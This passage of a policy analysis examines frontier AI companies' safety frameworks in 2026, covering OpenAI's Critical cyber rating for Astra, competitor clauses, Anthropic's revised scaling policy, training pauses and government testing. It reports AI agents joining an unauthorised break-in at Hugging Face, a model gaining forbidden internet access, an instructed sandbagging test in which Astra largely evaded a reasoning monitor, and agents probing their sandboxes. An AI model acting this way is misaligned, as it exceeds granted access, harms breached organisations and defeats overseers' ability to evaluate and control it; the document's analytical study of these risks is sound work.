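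| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical; at Critical, a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra work met the new controls and that much of it remained paused; said it would revise the framework | Nothing firm, but OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical |
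| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release | A judgement on all the evidence about the model's abilities and its safeguards |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its advanced cyber abilities reserved for a small group, and published a system card | Adequate safeguards before release, and a public account of the tests and the reasons for the decision |

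OpenAI acted quickly at first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, it announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent.

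Whether this was the required halt depends on how one reads the framework. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A strict reader could say the company needed only to write the standard down, but most readers would probably expect it to stop until the safeguards were in place. OpenAI did something in between, stopping the work that failed its new controls and continuing the rest. It could also point out that on 7 August it had not yet found the model to be Critical.

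An outsider cannot check whether the new controls met a standard for the Critical level, because the framework doesn't contain one. Its examples of safeguards are for the High level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that update would have been the natural time to add one. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and was still planning the update.

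The threshold clearly led to the special rules for Astra, but it explains only part of the slowdown. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in training its latest models and tied its new caution both to that incident and to Astra's abilities.

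Under the new rules, monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covered. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

#### The evidence that Astra was Critical

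By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, a browser's source code and ordinary research tools. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. When they asked Astra to try the official release, it succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

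The automated tests were less conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 recent flaws, on which Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during this test.

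An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. OpenAI's own experiments covered only a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold, so it deserves some credit for calling the model Critical.

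#### The decision to release it

OpenAI released Astra despite classifying it as Critical. The framework allows the company to release such a model if its safeguards are good enough, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) OpenAI said they were. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used tricks to get around its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model didn't refuse. The company also tested whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of completing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

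OpenAI then released Astra widely but offered its advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow. The company argued that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It also admitted that its filters would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work and tasks unrelated to security. Blocking defensive work leaves flaws unfixed, but filters that are too loose help attackers.

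OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk or say how much the benefits to defenders influenced its decision. Its evidence shows that Astra's safeguards are much better than the previous model's, but not how low the chance of severe harm is. The main practical consequence of using capability thresholds is that the company told the public fairly clearly when it would become concerned about a model, but much less clearly what would resolve that concern.

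### A model between two thresholds

Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of the company's biological and chemical thresholds but not the next. While OpenAI had to show that its safeguards could handle a dangerous ability, Anthropic also had to show that its model lacked a more dangerous one. This is difficult because a model may fail a test even if it could do the task in other circumstances.

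OpenAI also rated Astra High but not Critical in biology, and published the scores behind the rating. In the scores for the High tests, OpenAI counted a refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may still know how to help.

| Level | What the test asks the model to do | Warning level | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 31% | 63% |
| High | Correct published laboratory procedures | 54% | 45% |
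| High | Answer questions that rely on hands-on knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| High | Correct unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Predict how well altered virus shells package | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| Critical | Predict how changes affect a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predict which animal cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predict how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

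Astra passed the warning level on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. One of those results, on questions about hands-on knowledge, depended on OpenAI counting refusals as successes, which is a sensible way to err on the side of caution. Before that adjustment, Astra scored only 63%.

The threshold for Critical is less well supported. The tests measure skills that OpenAI thinks a designer of new pathogens would need, and Astra's failure on all four is evidence that it lacks those skills. But OpenAI said it was difficult to choose a warning level for three of the tests. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a comparison based on biological data for the evolution test. It also retired two older tests, including one in which early versions of the model had found a clue to the answer in a variable name.

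OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in cybersecurity and biology. It added cybersecurity safeguards as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, but in biology it concluded from four failed tests that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. The difference may be reasonable, because the evidence in cybersecurity was stronger. Still, a company that promises to act when it "cannot rule out" a danger should explain what result would let it rule that danger out.

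Several companies have already acted because they were unsure whether their models had reached the lower biological threshold. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### When the wording is vague

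The British government once suggested that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. Pistillo cites this advice and reports that many researchers think the companies' thresholds don't meet this standard. They complained, for instance, that people could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in the first version of OpenAI's framework. In the second version, OpenAI specified that the assistance is to novices and is compared with a 2021 baseline, which helps, but people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

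The cyber thresholds have similar problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level vague and the Critical level "extremely high". It also objects that OpenAI hadn't made clear how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Astra has since reached the Critical level, so that threshold was less remote than it looked, but the objection about safeguards still applies.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Nobody knew in 2025 exactly what an AI model would do to a browser in 2026, and a very precise threshold can miss a danger that takes an unexpected form. A company may also want to let experts use their judgement when a test is faulty, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra's perfect score was inflated. But allowing that judgement would also let another company dismiss a result it disliked.

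Pistillo proposes replacing broad thresholds with a standard list of the smaller skills a model must have before it can perform a dangerous task. Industry bodies and standards organisations would write the list, and all companies would test for the same skills. This would make results easier to compare and could give earlier warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and six months later could not rule out Critical, so more steps between the two levels would have been useful. Agreeing on which skills are necessary would be difficult, especially if a model could reach the same result by another route.

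### When a developer judges its own model

OpenAI designs most of its tests, chooses the warning levels, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reject their advice. The board can overrule him, but OpenAI doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company to release a model.

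OpenAI's finding about Astra's abilities was more alarming than Irregular's results alone would have justified, which suggests that a company won't always be lenient with itself. But a company loses less by admitting that its model is powerful than by admitting that its safeguards are inadequate, and a Critical finding can even serve as advertising. The release depended on the judgement about safeguards, which OpenAI based on an internal report. It published only a summary of that report. Tests by outsiders, including government institutes, can help, but under the framework OpenAI decides when it needs them.

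A model could also mislead its developer by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. Because OpenAI had instructed Astra to sandbag, the result doesn't show that the model would do so on its own. But capability thresholds only work if tests reveal what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should either find a test that overcomes sandbagging or assume that the model is more capable than it appears.

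Bengio and colleagues warn more broadly that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI acknowledged part of this on 9 September, six days after it released Astra, when it added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable.

Courts, rather than companies, may eventually have the final say on what the companies' safety promises mean. METR notes that California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly that law, when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied it, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A violation could cost the company millions of dollars.

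### When companies revise thresholds

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether a company is learning from experience or dropping an inconvenient promise.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The new version drops the low and medium levels and allows the release of a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no practical part in its work. It also called its old method of judging safeguards flawed, because that method repeated the capability tests on the protected model. The new method examines each safeguard separately. That is probably better science, but the new release rule replaces a fairly simple limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

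OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the framework. It said that many of the risks needed a response from society as a whole, that its usage rules already covered political manipulation, and that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the company should still act even if society must act too. OpenAI made the framework stricter in some respects. It gave AI self-improvement its own category, since a sudden acceleration in research could overwhelm the company's oversight. Its general reasons for the revision were that stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases would need faster tests, and a year of experience had shown the company how to do the work better.

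In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again because the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing. It wanted one set of rules for monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. Its reason is strong, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or use of models with tools.

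The timing still invites suspicion, because OpenAI is rewriting its most important limits while it has a model that exceeds one of them, and it knows what each possible wording would require it to give up. It could address this by judging any model already in training under both the old and new text and publishing both results.

OpenAI will also need to decide what level comes after Critical. Under the EU's code, a company's levels for each risk must include at least one that its model has not reached, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and California's law, and it still calls the framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI would have to add a higher cyber level for the framework itself to meet the EU's rule.

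## Keeping a promise to stop when competitors carry on

In the most demanding Seoul commitment, each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the threshold. The promise makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. But a company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors, while their models expose the public to much the same danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks with this problem in mind, and both paused some of their work in 2026.

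### Why stopping alone is costly

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that has reached a threshold, and neither can yet make its model safe. Each can stop or carry on. The numbers here are invented and stand for value to the company.

- Each company earns a profit of 5 if both stop and 6 if both carry on. If only one carries on, it earns 9 and the other earns 1.
- Each unsafe model costs both companies 3 in expected harm, whichever of them built it. An accident would bring lawsuits, lost trust and stricter laws for the whole industry.

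| | B stops | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 6 |
| A carries on | A 6, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by stopping and 6 by carrying on. If B carries on, A loses 2 by stopping and gets 0 by carrying on. So A does better by carrying on in either case, and so does B. They both end up with 0 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if both companies fully understand the danger.

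The result depends on the numbers, though. Each pair in the next table shows what A gets by holding back, then what it gets by carrying on.

| What changes | If B holds back | If B carries on | A's better reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 or 6 | −2 or 0 | Carry on |
| Each unsafe model costs both companies 4.5 | 5 or 4.5 | −3.5 or −3 | Do the same as B |
| Each unsafe model costs both companies 6 | 5 or 3 | −5 or −6 | Stop |
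| A short delay is enough to make a model safe | 6 or 5 | 1 or 0 | Delay |
| A rule fines any company 3 for carrying on | 5 or 3 | −2 or −3 | Stop |

If the harm to the companies would be large enough, stopping is the better choice even for a company that cares only about itself. But much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and such a company ignores that harm unless a court or a government makes it pay.

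In the row for a short delay, A is assumed to lose 2 points of profit if B doesn't wait, and nothing if B does. The delay removes the 3 points of harm from A's own model, so A does better by delaying whatever B does. If the extra safeguards removed only half that harm, A would again do better by carrying on when B doesn't wait.

A company also behaves differently if it can see what its competitor is doing. Suppose A and B face the original choice again with every new model, and each stops only for as long as the other does. If A breaks the pause and B notices, A gains 1 point once and then loses 5 points in every later round, so A does better to keep the pause. But A may still be tempted to break it if B cannot tell what A is training, or if a single round could give A a lead that B would never close.

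A shared rule works even when the companies don't trust each other, but it has to cover both. If only A's government imposes the fine, A stops and loses 2 while B gets 6, which leaves A worse off than it would be with no rule.

AI companies' leads are short enough for a delay to matter. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading US companies as often only a few months apart, and Chinese models as generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but at most about a quarter of the lead over China.

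### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if the model's risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. If the risk remained "critical", OpenAI had to pause development.

The version of April 2025 still requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but it adds a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

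- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a competitor's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is reasonable for misuse. An attacker whom OpenAI refuses will go to the competitor, so the refusal prevents little. The argument is much weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, because a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger from the first.

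The conditions prevent OpenAI from copying its least careful competitor, but they tie its minimum standard to that competitor. If that competitor blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the last condition by blocking slightly more than half. Only the condition on overall risk would then restrain OpenAI, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Competitors can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect similar models. The clause requires OpenAI to make a public statement when it lowers a requirement, but OpenAI may not have to make one when the group judges an existing requirement more leniently.

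*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique of this version discussed earlier, takes a relatively relaxed view of biological and cyber misuse. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, and people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened, so a full halt would be less necessary for such models. Withdrawing a model does not help if someone has stolen it, or if the first serious misuse is already a catastrophe.

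### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a bigger change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

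Its promises now depend on the competition.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have a similar model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
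| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The Seoul promise covers the last situation too. In terms of the payoff tables, Anthropic promises to stop if B is far behind or is also being careful, and leaves its choice open if B carries on. That is sensible when the harm takes 4.5 points from each company, but less so when it takes 6, because A should then stop even if B carries on.

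The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In a later version of the policy, from July 2026, the company specified that faster research alone would not meet this test if the overall pace of progress stayed constant. A model could therefore be dangerous in other ways long before either promise applied.

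Anthropic explained the change, as the Seoul text requires, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if its risks would remain intolerable. A company might argue that the two are consistent if its thresholds count only the risk its model adds to the danger others have already created. Almost any release would then count as tolerable if a competitor had been careless.

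#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

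In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical problems:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a threshold. Models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
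- Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time thresholds required very costly safeguards. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some future safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

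Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also said the old policy had worked at the lower levels, where the promise had pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it introduced in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

The company's leaders were blunter about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member aptly compared the old rule to being tied to a mast, but Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew he would later want to get free.

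#### Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe

Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe, which goes further than the prisoner's dilemma. In the payoff table, A suffers if it stops alone, but the world has one unsafe model instead of two. Anthropic's claim holds only if its presence at the frontier reduces the danger from other companies' models by more than its own models add.

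There is some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first framework, and some companies adopted similar filters against biological weapons. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

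But he also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that encourages better practice by leading also pushes its competitors to build faster. Both effects are hard to measure, so although Anthropic's argument may be right, readers can do little to check it from the policy.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that recruits can spread good practices but thinks even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". If so, speeding up the whole industry to spread it is a bad trade. He adds that although Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI cannot be built safely, Amodei does not explain why he would recognise this in time.

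Readers also disagreed about what the earlier promise had been. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that earlier explanations of such promises had relied on government action and had allowed for escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic's description in version 3 favours the second participant's reading, since it says the previous policy had required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

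After readers complained that parts of the new policy were unclear, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, it had added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. But any company is free to pause, so a competitor deciding whether to stop learns little from Anthropic saying so.

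### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' conduct was less pessimistic than their policies. Both paused some of their work without waiting for a competitor to do the same.

The first pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents it was testing, but METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

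| Work that the company paused in 2026 | What came before | What the framework required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: two weeks of training on its latest models in August, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Extra safeguards for Astra, but no pause of a set length |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained internet access that it was not meant to have | The pause was a response to an incident, not to a new threshold |
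| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company needed more time to meet its safety standards | Adequate safeguards before the release of any model at a High or Critical level |
| Anthropic: training of its next model, from November to January | The company raised its own standards, without an incident | Nothing, unless Anthropic believed it was clearly ahead |

OpenAI has given different explanations for the August pause. In August, it cited the incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. In September, it linked the pause to the incident and presented the pause as an example of its general promise to slow or stop work that posed an "unacceptable safety risk". An incident alone does not trigger any of the framework's thresholds. The evidence about Astra required OpenAI to add safeguards, but the incident probably explains why the pause also covered other models.

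The September pause followed another incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned of the resumption on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and cut off internet access during training.

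Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

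Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. It reported the pause at the end of August, a month after disclosing that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the companies promised in Seoul, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model. Reuters reported in September that the company had planned to release it in October, but that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) cites this decision as an example of the company pacing its work, and says that its new requirements, including a written argument that a model is safe, slow down releases. OpenAI says it needed more time, so it delayed the model rather than abandoning it.

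#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was the main delay, although some headlines described a pause in releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months.

Anthropic used the delay to protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

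Anthropic's delay was three times as long as OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, even though Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise. Anthropic had also delayed a product on its own before. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was.

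Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening after it announced the latest delay, less than two weeks after the company had listed on the stock market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is weak evidence that pausing costs companies little, because unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend. Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays".

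These pauses fit the short-delay row of the payoff table better than the original dilemma. A company can accept a delay of a few weeks, especially after an incident has shown it what carelessness might lead to. The Seoul promise also applies when no amount of time would be enough, and none of these pauses tested the promise in that situation.

A pause protects the public equally well while it lasts, whether or not the company promised it. But a company that announces beforehand when it would pause also gives its competitors a reason to stop with it. Anthropic's competitors could not have counted on this pause, and they don't know whether Anthropic will pause next time.

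### Calls for a shared slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to a collection of headlines in The AI Daily Brief (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It therefore requested the means to slow down, such as ways to check what other countries are training, but did not say when anyone should do so.

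AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's earlier plan called for an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. That would be quicker, but domestic companies would face penalties that their foreign competitors would not.

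In September, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would then manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and OpenAI later made a similar commitment, but the other two steps require governments to act.

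OpenAI asked for shared rules the same month. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company wanted international standards, including agreement on what counts as good evidence of safety, to help solve collective action problems. OpenAI was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, and said nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it could be done safely.

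#### The opposition

Some of the opposition came from within the industry. Days before the July letter, Nvidia and Microsoft led another that urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed it after a short delay, and Anthropic did not. OpenAI supported both open models and slower frontier development, but these aims conflict in practice. If governments later agree on a limit, a developer cannot take back a powerful model after releasing it for anyone to download.

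Others suspected the leading companies of protecting themselves. Business Today covered the accusation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress, and asked in its headline whether this was about safety or market control. The suspicion is fair, because an agreement among the leaders could keep newcomers out. It applies less to a rule that covers only the most capable models, although the leaders would then have an interest in where governments set the limit.

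Amodei opposes a complete halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Zvi replies that the worry about other countries is an argument only against a pause that excludes them. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, because if not, competition is not Amodei's real objection.

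On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes further than pacing.

#### From voluntary waiting to law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter period is a rough measure of how much delay the company will accept without a shared rule. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

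Existing laws do much less than Amodei proposes. Zhang and colleagues report that New York has passed a law similar to California's, which holds large developers to their published frameworks. The EU's code of practice asks developers to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level they have defined. These rules can hold a company to its own plan, but they don't require every company to stop at the same point.

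Laws that hold companies to their published frameworks may encourage them to promise less, since a company cannot break a promise that its framework does not contain. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Zvi takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. If he is right, a legal duty to follow a published framework would not necessarily make Anthropic keep even the limited promises to delay that remain in its policy.

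## Opening models to outside testing and reporting the results

Companies usually judge whether a model has reached a threshold, or whether its safeguards are good enough, using tests that only they have seen. Outside testers have gained much better access to models since the Bletchley summit, but in most cases the company still decides who may test, for how long, and how much they may publish.

### What companies accepted at Bletchley

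In the Bletchley testing understanding, companies accepted a growing role for governments in outside testing. According to the text published by the UK government, each government's role covers models developed in its country, under its laws. Governments also planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

No company promised to hand over a model, to announce a release in advance or to wait for a tester's verdict. The UK government's press release described the plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. Governments would now do some of the testing, but companies would still decide whether to release their models. The plan was also limited to home-grown models, so the American companies that made most of the models the UK wanted to test had no obligation to it, even though the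 UK had founded the first safety institute.

Companies were slow at first to give outside testers access to their models. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. By the spring of 2024, it seemed to have had no special access to a new model since then, and other outside testers didn't seem to have had much more.

Companies have real reasons to hesitate over outside testing. Testing before release can delay them when competition is close, and each outsider with access might leak a secret or lose a password. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify controlling access carefully more than they justify refusing it, because a company can keep a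 model on its own computers while the tester works.

The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US institute, promising it access to major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the agreements as the first of their kind. They were more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, but still voluntary.

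### How a government test works

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The American agreements were memorandums of understanding, which set out how the two sides intend to cooperate on research, testing and reducing the risks that testers find.

How much the institute can learn depends on the access the developer gives it. With ordinary access, testers send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. They learn more if the developer also switches off its filters, lets them read the model's reasoning or tells them how it trained the model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what that means in practice.

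Outside evaluators also need enough time, because getting the best performance out of a model often takes many attempts. They generally get little, and governments and companies have set no common minimum for testing time. A developer that provides a model a few days before its launch can truthfully say that outsiders tested it, even if they didn't have time to test it thoroughly.

The institute then gives the developer its findings and may publish some of them. It has to leave out details that would help an attacker, and the developer may object to revealing trade secrets. The developer can respond by adding safeguards, training the model further or delaying the release. It can also do nothing, because neither the Bletchley understanding nor the American agreements gave an institute the power to block a model.

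#### The institutes and their network

The British and American institutes have both changed their names and narrowed their aims. When the UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to develop voluntary standards with industry and test for demonstrable risks to national security. Companies can still work with a government tester in each country, but these testers now focus less on harms such as discrimination.

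In Seoul, leaders had agreed to cooperate on safety science, and in November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco as an international network. In an early joint exercise, several of them tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Without a common method, a company can quote whichever institute's result it prefers, but it may also have to repeat the same work in every country.

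Some of the cooperation is between pairs of institutes. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on good evaluation practice and share research findings.

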